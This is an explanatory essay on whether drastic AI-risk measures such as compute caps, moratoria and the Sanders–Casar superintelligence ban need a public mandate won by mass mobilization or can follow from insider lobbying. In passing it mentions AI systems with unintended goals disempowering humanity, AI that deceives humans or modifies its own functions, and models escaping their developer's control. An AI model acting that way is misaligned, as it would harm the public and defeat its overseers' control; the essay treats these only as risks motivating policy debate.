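# Democratic legitimacy as an argument for mass mobilization on AI risk

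## What measures are in dispute, and what makes a decision legitimate?

Proponents of the democratic-legitimacy argument for mass mobilization on AI risk say that a government needs the public's open authorisation before it caps computing power, halts advanced AI development or signs a treaty to do either, and that privately persuading officials cannot replace that authorisation. Opponents say that officials and experts who see a serious danger may act before most people have formed a view, and answer to the public afterwards.

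They are mainly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list four risks: AI systems with unintended goals could disempower humanity, malicious people could use AI to design weapons, an arms race could end in war, and whoever controls the strongest systems could entrench their own power. Some people who build AI share the worry. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at the AI company Anthropic, considers the risk from present models low but, as Common Dreams reported in September 2026, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

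People on both sides tend to confuse whether a measure is legitimate, meaning that people ought to obey it, with whether it will pass and last. A bill can fail in committee even if it would have been legitimate as law, and illegitimate laws can last for a century.

### Compute caps, treaties and moratoria

Compute is the processing power needed to train or run an AI model. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the total used in training is a key determinant of what a large model can do.

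A *compute cap* is a legal limit on the computing power that anyone may build or use for AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre gives the example of a cap of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. Under the counting rules, a company that adjusts an existing model has to add the compute that went into the original, and a company that trains a small model on a larger one's output has to count the compute for both. Otherwise a developer could split a forbidden training run into permitted pieces. Aguirre argues for limiting compute rather than dangerous abilities because rivals will accept only a limit they can verify. Nobody can reliably verify what a complex program will be able to do, he argues, but the huge amount of computing behind it is much easier to control.

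A *treaty* in this debate is an international agreement that imposes a cap or a halt on the states that join it. One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and have governments monitor runs above 10^22. Its cap is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Aguirre's cap would have allowed a run three hundred times larger than that. So a person who favours "a compute cap" may want either to stop AI from going much further or to roll it back.

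A *moratorium* is a legal halt to a kind of AI development until a set date or until some condition is met. The most important current example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in September 2026. The bill would combine a permanent ban with a temporary halt and create a regulator to administer both.

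The first disputed measure is a ban on artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes AI that only matches human performance.

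The bill goes further and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. A hostile commentary, Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), focuses on the first trait listed, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that existing models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies have already built. On the wording that Reason quotes, the objection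 looks right, and it matters for any claim of a mandate because people who want to ban superintelligence may not know that the bill also covers existing systems.

The halt covers "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Sanders and Casar's bill would give the department an advisory board of AI experts and the job of supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face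 forced dissolution, commonly called the "corporate death penalty". Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls.

None of this is law. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by 2 December, when *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) described its prospects. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November, and Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress in January. The majority will help him get hearings and perhaps a vote, but a presidential signature will be harder to get. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Congress needs two thirds of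 both chambers to override a veto. Casar has also floated a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract Republicans.

Sanders's earlier bill can cause confusion because it is called a moratorium but is in effect closer to a compute cap. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. Companies could still train whatever they like on the machines they have.

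### How these differ from lighter rules

Compute caps, moratoria, and treaties that impose either count as *drastic measures* in this debate. Most AI rules so far are milder, including some that also use compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how a law can use training compute to identify the models whose makers must report to a regulator or run safety evaluations. A company that crosses that kind of threshold can carry on if it meets those requirements, whereas one that crosses the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill has to stop, and its staff risk prison if it doesn't.

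The coercion would also reach beyond AI companies. Barnett and colleagues, who favour building the capacity for a halt, list measures that one might require, including tracking chips from the factory onwards, inspecting data centres, banning certain lines of research, monitoring researchers' computers, and following where key researchers are and whom they work for. The list also includes limits on sales of personal computers and gaming hardware, though they hope a regime could spare consumer machines unless capable models had already spread or dangerous work had come to need very little compute. They call this a significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development. They also argue that waiting would be worse, because controlling dangerous AI after its release would take much more invasive measures, if it were possible at all. That is an argument about whether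 the intrusion is worth it, which is a separate question from who may decide.

Almost everyone would also share the losses from a halt, including people who never build a model. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower families' costs. ITIF (2026) called a ban "a profound mistake". Even someone who doubts the size of these gains can accept that a halt would deprive people of something.

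A disclosure rule that turns out badly is fairly easy to repeal, but drastic measures are designed to last. The ban in the Sanders–Casar bill is permanent, and its pause has no end date, so the pause could run for years if Congress were slow to fund the new department or a president slow to staff it. One of the plans that Barnett and colleagues compare aims to prevent superintelligence for two decades. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) accepts that making such systems safe may be impossible, in which case it says governments should never permit their training. It adds that enforcement would probably have to tighten over time, since training gets cheaper every year and could one day be possible on consumer hardware.

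The difference is one of degree, since disclosure duties also bind people. But people have more reason to ask who gave anyone the right to impose a measure when it compels more, costs more or lasts longer.

### Legality, legitimacy and mandate

A decision is *legal* when the people who made it had the power to do so under the rules in force and followed the procedure those rules require. Lawyers can usually settle this. Legitimacy is harder to settle, partly because the word has two uses. *Political Legitimacy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them descriptive and normative.

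In the normative sense, a decision is legitimate if it really has a right to bind people. *Democratic legitimacy* is that right when it comes from the way people authorised the decision and from their power to contest it. Some theorists hold that a fair procedure is enough, while others think the quality of the decision also counts. Much of the dispute over AI is about how far strong authorisation beforehand can make up for weak contestation afterwards, or the reverse.

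*Perceived legitimacy*, which belongs to the descriptive use, is people's belief that a decision has the right to bind them. Surveys can measure it, but it differs from approval. A voter who detests a new tax may pay it without complaint because she thinks parliament was entitled to impose it. Another may welcome a policy but think the government had no right to adopt it by decree. The 68% of likely voters who backed the Sanders–Casar proposal in a September poll were expressing approval.

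A *public mandate* is narrower than any of these. It is the public's visible authorisation of a specific course of action. Politicians claim mandates freely. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that in November 2026 voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centres, and that Sanders called the result "an unmistakable message" in a Senate speech that also asked for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The measures concerned data centres, so on this strict definition, treating the result as a mandate on superintelligence needs an argument.

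Finally, *output legitimacy* is legitimacy claimed on the basis of good results rather than public authorisation. People often defend central banks and food inspectors this way. The defence is awkward for a ban on superintelligence, because the ban's drawbacks would be visible but its good result would be a catastrophe that never happened.

Suppose the next Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act by one vote, after an election in which candidates had hardly mentioned the subject, and the president signed it. The Act would be legal unless a court struck it down, but it would have no public mandate. Surveys might or might not show that most people accepted Congress's right to pass it. Whether it had democratic legitimacy would depend on whether the vote of an elected majority is enough for a measure of this kind, and reasonable people would disagree about that. Its output legitimacy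 could be judged only after its effects were known.

A decision can be legal and publicly accepted while the moral case against it is overwhelming. British law permitted the slave trade until 1807, and most of the British public accepted it for most of its history, but the enslaved people had no part in authorising it and no means of contesting it. An act can also be illegal and unpopular but right. Black students who sat down at segregated lunch counters in the American South in 1960 were jailed for trespass, and most of their white neighbours thought them in the wrong; few people would now agree. Campaigners on AI risk can rely on the students' example only up to a point, because a sit-in challenges a rule without imposing one on anybody else, while a compute cap imposes a rule on everybody. Being right about the danger therefore does not by itself give advocates of a cap the standing that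 the students had.

### Insider lobbying and mass mobilization

*Insider lobbying* means persuading officials, legislators or companies without organising the public. *Mass mobilization* means organising large numbers of people to press for a measure through votes, letters, petitions and protest. A campaign can do both. British abolitionists lobbied members of Parliament while they built popular support, and the legal slave trade ended two decades after they founded their committee in 1787.

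AI safety advocates at first worked almost entirely within institutions. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how people took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, and helped bring about safety testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act, a British institute that evaluates models, and a transparency regime in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump later rescinded.

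The argument over appealing to the public dates from 2023. That year more than 1,000 scientists and industry figures signed an open letter that asked AI companies to pause for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter had no mass movement behind it. The same year, the writer Erik Hoel urged safety advocates to copy climate activists, whose method he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". PauseAI has since organised protests for a halt that would last until developers can build powerful systems safely and "keep them under democratic control". Others in the field think mass mobilization is a mistake. The researcher Anton Leicht expects a popular movement to adopt crude slogans and unworkable proposals, and to embarrass the serious organisations by association.

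Most of this argument has been about what works, but the case from democratic legitimacy would apply even if lobbying worked perfectly.

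## Why would drastic measures need a public mandate that lobbying cannot supply?

Suppose a few dozen lobbyists persuade the right committee chairs, Congress slips a compute cap into a spending bill, and most Americans first hear of it when an AI product they use disappears. Some campaigners who wanted the cap would still think Congress had wronged the public. Others would worry only that the next Congress would repeal it. People who say AI policy "needs a public mandate" may be making either complaint.

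Set out in steps, the argument for mass mobilization runs like this:

1. Drastic measures would coerce many people, cost almost everyone something and be hard to undo.
2. A government has the right to impose measures of that kind only if it has a public mandate for them.
3. Persuading officials in private cannot create a public mandate.
4. So a government that adopts drastic measures on the strength of insider lobbying alone has no right to impose them.
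5. Mass mobilization is what creates a public mandate.
6. So people who want drastic measures need mass mobilization.

Few people dispute that drastic measures are coercive and costly. Almost by definition, private persuasion cannot supply a public mandate, since a mandate has to be visible and outsiders don't see private meetings. The argument therefore depends on whether the right to impose drastic measures requires a public mandate, and whether mass mobilization creates one.

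The claim about rights is a moral one, but campaigners often replace it with a practical one. In the *political* version, officials who agree with a drastic measure still won't adopt it until they can see that voters want it. In the *durability* version, a government can adopt the measure without public backing, but a later one will repeal it or quietly stop enforcing it. If Congress passed the cap in the spending bill, the political version would be wrong about that case, and if the cap were still in force twenty years later, the durability version would be wrong too. Neither outcome would affect the moral objection.

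The political version of the argument is by far the most common among AI campaigners, and PauseAI adds the durability version. Campaigners mostly mention the moral version in passing, and political philosophers have developed it much more fully than any campaigner has.

### Knowing better and having the right to decide

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, wrote *Democratic Authority* (2008) partly to answer the old argument that people who know better than others what should be done should be in charge. Estlund grants that some people may well know better, but he denies that anything follows about who should rule. He replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

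His reason is that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, particularly on political questions, so "we know best" is not such a justification even when it is true. In the case of AI, a researcher who correctly puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% has given everyone a strong reason to want a compute cap, but this does not give the right to impose one to the researcher, or to an official whose only credential is that the researcher convinced them.

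Elected legislators have another claim to authority, though, which Estlund defends. He thinks democratic procedures have authority because they do better than chance at reaching good decisions and don't require anyone to accept a rival's claim to superior wisdom. Experts do not rule when Congress listens to them and then votes. So his argument counts heavily against a cap that scientists or companies impose by themselves, but hardly at all against one that Congress enacts after scientists have lobbied for it.

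In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, criticises proposals that promise better decisions if citizens defer to the judgement of others. Those others may be experts, a citizens' assembly chosen by lot, or a majority that feels no duty to justify its decisions to those it outvoted. She objects to *blind deference*, where people must obey decisions although they cannot check or influence the thinking behind them. She accepts delegation, in which citizens hand over a task but keep the means of controlling how others do it.

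Her argument about citizens' assemblies also applies to lobbying. Members of an assembly start out as a fair sample of the public, but after weeks of study they no longer think as the public does, so other citizens have no particular reason to trust that they would have reached the same view themselves. Legislators who have sat through several private briefings on superintelligence are in a similar position. They may have excellent reasons for backing a moratorium, but their constituents haven't heard those reasons.

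Lafont also argues on practical grounds that laws work only if people do their part, so a government that doesn't change its citizens' minds won't get the results it hoped for. A compute cap would depend on engineers who report violations, companies that keep honest records and voters who go on paying for inspectors.

Still, neither philosopher requires a visible vote of approval before each serious measure. Lafont defends courts that can strike down legislation, because a citizen who goes to court can make the state give her reasons, however few people agree with her. Lafont cares most that people can contest a decision and get an answer. The strict form of the moral version, which requires the public to authorise the particular measure beforehand, goes further than either philosopher. Their views support a weaker form, in which officials who impose a compute cap owe the public an open argument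 about it and a real chance to overturn it.

### PauseAI's theory of change

PauseAI's fullest account of why it organises the public is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an essay published around June 2026 by da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive. It begins with an imaginary meeting in which a policy expert briefs a member of the European Parliament on catastrophic AI risk. The briefing is excellent and she more or less believes it, but she does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and no constituent has ever written to her about it. The essay then imagines the same meeting after voters have been writing to her steadily for six months. The expert makes the same case, and now it is politically possible for her to act on it.

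They set out five conditions for an international pause:

- a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain politically from signing;
- broad agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position;
- enough political will in several major governments to make staying out unattractive;
- a technical and governance framework that is ready to use;
- the capacity to turn a sudden event, such as an AI disaster, into political action before attention fades.

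PauseAI thinks it can help supply the mandate, the political will and the capacity to react. It leaves elite agreement and the technical framework mainly to credible experts and policy organisations such as ControlAI (a campaign group that briefs politicians) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Da Rui and Fournes use "mandate" in an unusual sense, judging it sufficient when leaders gain from signing. An organised minority could create that incentive. If 2% of voters cared only about this issue and both parties needed their votes, leaders would gain from signing even though the other 98% had authorised nothing. So this sense of "mandate" fits the political version of the argument well but the moral version badly.

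They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly to explain how a constituency gets politicians' attention. Tilly thought that movements impress the powerful by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They answer the worry about clumsy letters from amateurs by saying that representatives look at how many people wrote and how much trouble those people took, and pay little attention to the prose. This answer fits poorly with PauseAI's own software, which lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Such emails add to the numbers but do little to show commitment.

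Fournes adds that, in his experience of quantitative finance, fund managers lose clients when they lose money alone, but not when everyone else loses money too. He thinks politicians who worry about AI have the same reason to stay quiet until enough respectable people have voiced that worry.

The evidence for this is thin, and the most concrete piece is a single conversation. At a PauseAI conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes write in their summary that the MEP "could not act without public support", but in the body of the essay Bricmont only asks for more of it. The milder version is weaker evidence, because a friendly politician might say the same to any campaigner.

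The same conference also provides evidence to the contrary. Eight MEPs attended, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, gave the keynote. In response to the conference, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, suggested that the code of practice for general-purpose AI might be extended towards conditional restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds. This looks a lot like insider lobbying. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London the same month, drew about 300 people, so he cannot have been responding to mass public pressure.

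Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments agreed earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They argue that AI is different because companies and states have such powerful incentives to continue. The political version of the argument is therefore that officials need visible support when rich and well-organised interests oppose them. This is more believable than a claim that they always need it, and it fits AI better than it fits cloning, from which few people expected to make much money.

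They also argue from durability, writing that a constituency makes a policy achievable when it is proposed and keeps it in force after it passes. They expect industry to pressure representatives who agree only in private, and they think a movement could protect a pause by increasing the social penalty for breaking it. How often governments reverse unpopular safeguards is a historical question. But even if reversals are common, durability doesn't require the public to agree first, because support that developed two years after a law took effect would protect it just as well.

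### Outsiders, insiders and the suspicion of power-seeking

Holly Elmore, who now leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, made much of the political case in 2023. Borrowing terms from animal advocacy, she argued that AI safety had played only the "inside game" and neglected the "outside game" of public pressure, because until ChatGPT most people thought AI risk was science fiction. In her view, voters' support would help politicians resist the industry's lobbyists and let advocates concede less in negotiations.

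She also thought that insiders weakened their own warnings. Most people find it odd that anyone would help build a technology they think may kill everyone, and they may conclude that the warnings are insincere or an attempt to capture the regulator. To the complaint that protesters' demands are too crude to legislate, she answered that the public's job is to show what a law should achieve, and that legislators and experts can write the text. She feared most that AI risk would become a partisan cause, but she accepted that danger because she expected the subject to become political whatever advocates did.

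Most of these are reasons to think that public pressure produces better laws. She came closest to the moral version of the argument in saying she felt it was wrong to keep a warning from the public when the people behind it weren't on course to solve the problem themselves.

A year later, Richard Ngo (2024) asked in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* how AI safety advocates looked to outsiders. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to act in ways that increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, steer jobs and grants to people who share their concern, and try to keep some research and models from being released. Outsiders can't check motives, so they judge by the effect on the balance of power and push back. Ngo's examples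 of the backlash include journalism that treats AI safety as a conspiracy, criticism of billionaire funding, and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI.

His first remedy was to pay more attention to legitimacy, by informing the public and building mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also advised advocates to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent. He later added that the most important change might be to drop the idea that it is one's job to *ensure* that things go well, because people who think that way end up trying to control others.

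If Ngo is right, lobbying privately for a drastic measure is about the worst combination available, because a small, well-funded group with access to officials would be asking the state to take control of the world's most valuable machines. But he wants advocates to protect perceived legitimacy, and a group can look less power-hungry without having any better right to decide. Informing people is also different from organising them behind a demand. A movement that tries to force a moratorium through Congress is still seeking power, even if it does so openly.

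One reader who reviewed the post later thought it had aged badly. The reader argued that any issue that becomes prominent in the American electoral system also becomes partisan, so advocates who draw more public attention to an issue reduce their chance of passing a law.

### What happens when nobody is watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives the campaigners their best evidence against relying on quiet persuasion. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) he studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Organised managers mostly got the rules they wanted, whichever parties were in office, as long as voters paid no attention. Takeover law is technical and wins few votes, so politicians had little reason to master it and deferred to the managers' expertise, as did many journalists. But voters understood executive pay and were angry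 about it, and on that issue the managers lost much of their advantage.

A business lobby's money and expertise have more influence when an issue has low salience. AI companies know far more about their systems than any legislator does, and they can afford many lobbyists. Safety advocates who keep the subject quiet are therefore competing where their opponents are strongest, which matters more for measures that would cost the companies more. A disclosure rule might pass with little public attention, but the industry will fight as hard as it can against a cap that stops the next generation of models.

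Culpepper's work is a limited guide to AI risk. He studied corporate governance, where both sides were arguing about money and control, and nobody claimed that a wrong decision could kill everyone. He also found only that business loses its advantage when voters are watching, not that reformers then get their way. Once an issue is prominent and legislators have to settle it by formal law, he expects the parties to fight over it, and the reader who criticised Ngo's post would say that this is the problem.

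### The bill Anthropic circulated in private

A recent example of quiet politics in AI came from Anthropic, a company that asks for regulation. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay and a policy framework that called for mandatory testing of advanced models and government power to block dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic then turned the framework into legislative text and shared it confidentially with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

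*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws on AI safety but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone.

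Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Both would require outside evaluators to check AI companies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that Anthropic's draft had no licensing or standards for evaluators, so they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, and because state laws would be overridden, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that a court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to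 the developer, its users and the public. The draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of releasing the model.

Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, but he still thought it showed Anthropic putting its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He explained that the draft put public ideas into bill form for offices that had wanted to see how they would look, and that it left out some things the company hoped would become law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but he took the draft as a sign of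 the compromise Anthropic would accept and found it too weak.

Amodei gave his own account in a long December post, which *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, printed in full in translation. He took responsibility for two mistakes: staff had made a fragment look like a complete bill, and its override of state laws was too broad. He had not read the draft because the company wasn't yet seriously pushing to pass it. He now said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. He also defended the role of the courts, arguing that an agency that can block models at will often becomes lax, while one that has to justify itself to a judge has to be rigorous. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Calvin's complaint, which was about what the judge must consider.

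Campaigners can fairly say that the episode shows what private drafting tends to produce. The regulated company chose the thresholds and wrote the test for the court, and until somebody leaked the text, few potential objectors could see it. But the episode is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that drastic measures need a *mass* mandate. Anthropic was lobbying for a testing regime, which is far less drastic than a compute cap or a moratorium, and any resulting bill would have gone through public committees and votes. Once the text was exposed, a small circle of policy lawyers, advocates and writers made the company back down without any mass protest.

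Amodei also draws the opposite lesson, that going public can backfire. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. In 凤凰网's text, Amodei recalls spending several hours a day for weeks on amendments and on softening the industry's opposition, because he was convinced that the governor would veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He blames safety advocates for backing too strong a bill and making it a partisan matter on social media, which he thinks unintentionally strengthened the coalition against regulation that shaped the next two years. He has an obvious interest in this version of events. His own approach didn't save the bill either, although Anthropic offered it cautious support and he telephoned the governor.

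### The reply: persuaded officials have their own authority

Defenders of insider lobbying can accept almost all of the argument so far and still reject the conclusion, because they don't think lobbying was ever supposed to supply a mandate. Petitioning the government is lawful, and in the United States the First Amendment protects it. Lobbyists offer information and arguments, and elected officials decide what to make of them. An official who votes for a compute cap acts on the authority her voters gave her at the last election, and they can remove her at the next. On this view, her authority is the same whether she first heard the argument from a lobbyist or read it in a newspaper.

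ControlAI's insider lobbying of British parliamentarians is a good test because the group wants strict limits and has no product to sell. A team of about three people asked for meetings, explained why many researchers fear extinction from superintelligence, and invited each politician to sign a public statement. Leticia García, who gave many of the briefings, wrote in 2025 that she had met more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies, and that very few were up to date on AI. More than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties have since signed. ControlAI publishes their names, so any voter can see where a signatory stands and complain. It also helps members of the public write to their representatives, so the campaign isn't purely an inside one.

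It is hard to see what the moral version of the argument would condemn here. Nobody deceived the public, and the politicians took their position openly. They also imposed nothing on anyone. Their statement asks the government for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which falls short of a cap or a halt. Some signatories sit in the unelected House of Lords, so an appeal to the authority of elected officials doesn't cover them, but a bill would still need to pass the elected House of Commons.

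The example gives more support to the political version of the argument. A hundred signatures have not produced a law, and the government's promised AI bill had stalled by mid-2026. Da Rui and Fournes would say that the signatories lack voters who care. That may be right, but the British government has other reasons to hesitate, including its hope of attracting investment from American AI companies. Nobody has shown which reason matters most.

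Campaigners can answer the point about authority. Elections give officials general permission to govern, but many constitutions require more, such as a two-thirds majority or a referendum, when the stakes are high enough. If halting a whole technology is such a decision, an ordinary vote by persuaded legislators isn't enough. But the decision would then need a special vote, which a constitution or a legislature provides.

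### From authorisation to mobilization

The weakest step in the argument is the move from needing public consent to needing a mass movement. Even if the moral version is right and no government may impose a compute cap without the public's visible consent, a party could win an election with the cap at the front of its manifesto, or a legislature could hold a referendum. Either would authorise the cap more clearly than any number of marches, because everyone could take part, including opponents of the cap and people who would never march. Letters and protests come from people who feel strongly, and it is doubtful that they can authorise anything on behalf of everyone else.

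In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, with a majority in every canton. Campaigners had forced the national vote by collecting the 100,000 signatures that Swiss law requires. The vote would not have taken place without this mobilization, but the moratorium's mandate came from the vote.

The Swiss case suggests how to repair the argument. Parties rarely choose to fight an election on a subject that divides their donors and that few voters mention, and Culpepper's work gives reason to think that the affected companies would prefer to keep it that way. A movement may be the only way to get the question put to voters. This is plausible, but it is a claim about political cause and effect, so evidence could prove it wrong. In this version of the argument, the movement's job is to make politicians seek the public's consent, rather than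 to stand in for that consent.

Few AI campaigners have concluded that they should demand a public vote. PauseAI publicly demands a pause anchored in a treaty, which is different from demanding a vote on whether to pause. Anyone who bases the case for a pause on public authorisation would have to want that vote, and to accept the result if the public said no.

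## When may experts and officials act ahead of public opinion?

Most laws pass without the public asking for them. Few voters could describe their country's rules on aircraft maintenance or bank capital, and hardly anyone thinks those rules lack authority for that reason. People who would let officials adopt a compute cap before the public has made up its mind start from this fact. They argue that democracies already have ways of authorising decisions that most citizens have never thought about, and that officials could use them to adopt a compute cap, as they would for any other measure. They can argue this without claiming that experts should rule.

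### Unaware, undecided or opposed

When officials act ahead of public opinion, it matters a good deal whether the public is unaware, undecided or opposed. If most people have never heard of training compute, an official who caps it isn't overriding their view, though she may deprive them of the chance to form one. If people know the arguments and can't agree, she has to settle a question they are still debating. Waiting for them to agree is also a choice, because companies keep training larger models in the meantime. If most people have thought about a cap and don't want one, she is overruling them and needs a much better reason.

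A justification for acting when the public is unaware may therefore fail when the public is opposed. Opinion can also change quickly once a measure takes effect. For example, people who had never heard of a compute cap may turn against it as soon as it delays a product they are waiting for.

### Burke and the representative's own judgement

In November 1774 the voters of Bristol elected Henry Cruger and Edmund Burke to Parliament. Cruger thought constituents' instructions should bind a member. Burke argued in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that a member should use his own judgement. Political scientists now call the first kind of representative a *delegate* and the second a *trustee*.

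Burke thought voters' wishes should have "great weight" with their member of Parliament, who should always put their interest ahead of his own. But he also told voters, "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment", and said that a member who gave up his judgment to please them would be betraying them. He accepted that the voters' will should win if government were purely a matter of will, but he thought it was a matter of reasoning. Members of Parliament decide after hearing the arguments, whereas voters who issue instructions decide before the debate and may live three hundred miles from it. He also denied that members were ambassadors for their towns, and said that the member for Bristol, once elected, had to seek the good of the whole country.

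PauseAI tells the story of a politician who believes a briefing on AI risk but does nothing because no constituent has written to her. On Burke's view, she is failing her constituents. She has heard evidence that they haven't, and she should act on it and then explain herself.

How far a representative may act ahead of public opinion depends on the kind of question she is deciding. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that Burke could be so confident because he treated interests as objective facts, which exist whether or not anyone feels them. If Bristol has a real interest that a careful person can discover, its voters can be wrong about it. Pitkin thought that the more a political question resembles a question of fact, the more sense it makes to leave it to a well-informed representative, and the more it depends on what people value, the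 more the representative has to consult them. Most political questions involve both. Whether a model trained with 10^27 operations could help someone build a biological weapon is mostly a question of fact. How many years of slower medical progress people should accept to avoid that danger depends mostly on what they value, and reading safety reports gives a legislator no special insight into that.

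According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin thought theorists should leave the dispute between trustees and delegates unsettled and protect the independence of both representatives and citizens, so that representatives can use their judgement and citizens can judge them for it. She also thought a representative who repeatedly goes against constituents' wishes owes them a good explanation in terms of their interests.

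Burke received such a judgement. He had acted against his constituents' wishes on trade with Ireland and other issues, and may well have been right. By 1780 he plainly could not win Bristol again, so he withdrew. His patron, Lord Rockingham, then found him a safe seat, which Burke held until he retired in 1794. Bristol's voters could stop him representing them but could not remove him from Parliament, so how well voters can check a trustee depends on how well the elections work.

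### Delegated authority and the example of central banks

A legislature can also delegate a decision to unelected officials. Central banks are the standard example. Elected politicians decide that prices should be stable, and appointed officials set interest rates, sometimes raising them when most borrowers want them to fall. Advocates of a compute cap might want a similar arrangement, since the right limit would change as companies learned to do more with less computing.

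In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out when officials may act ahead of public opinion. He thinks the best reason to let them is that they are better placed to keep long-term commitments. Politicians who face an election are tempted to break long-term promises for short-term popularity, while officials whose professional reputation depends on doing an assigned job are less so. He rejects the reason most people would give, that officials know more, because an expert body could publish its advice and let politicians decide.

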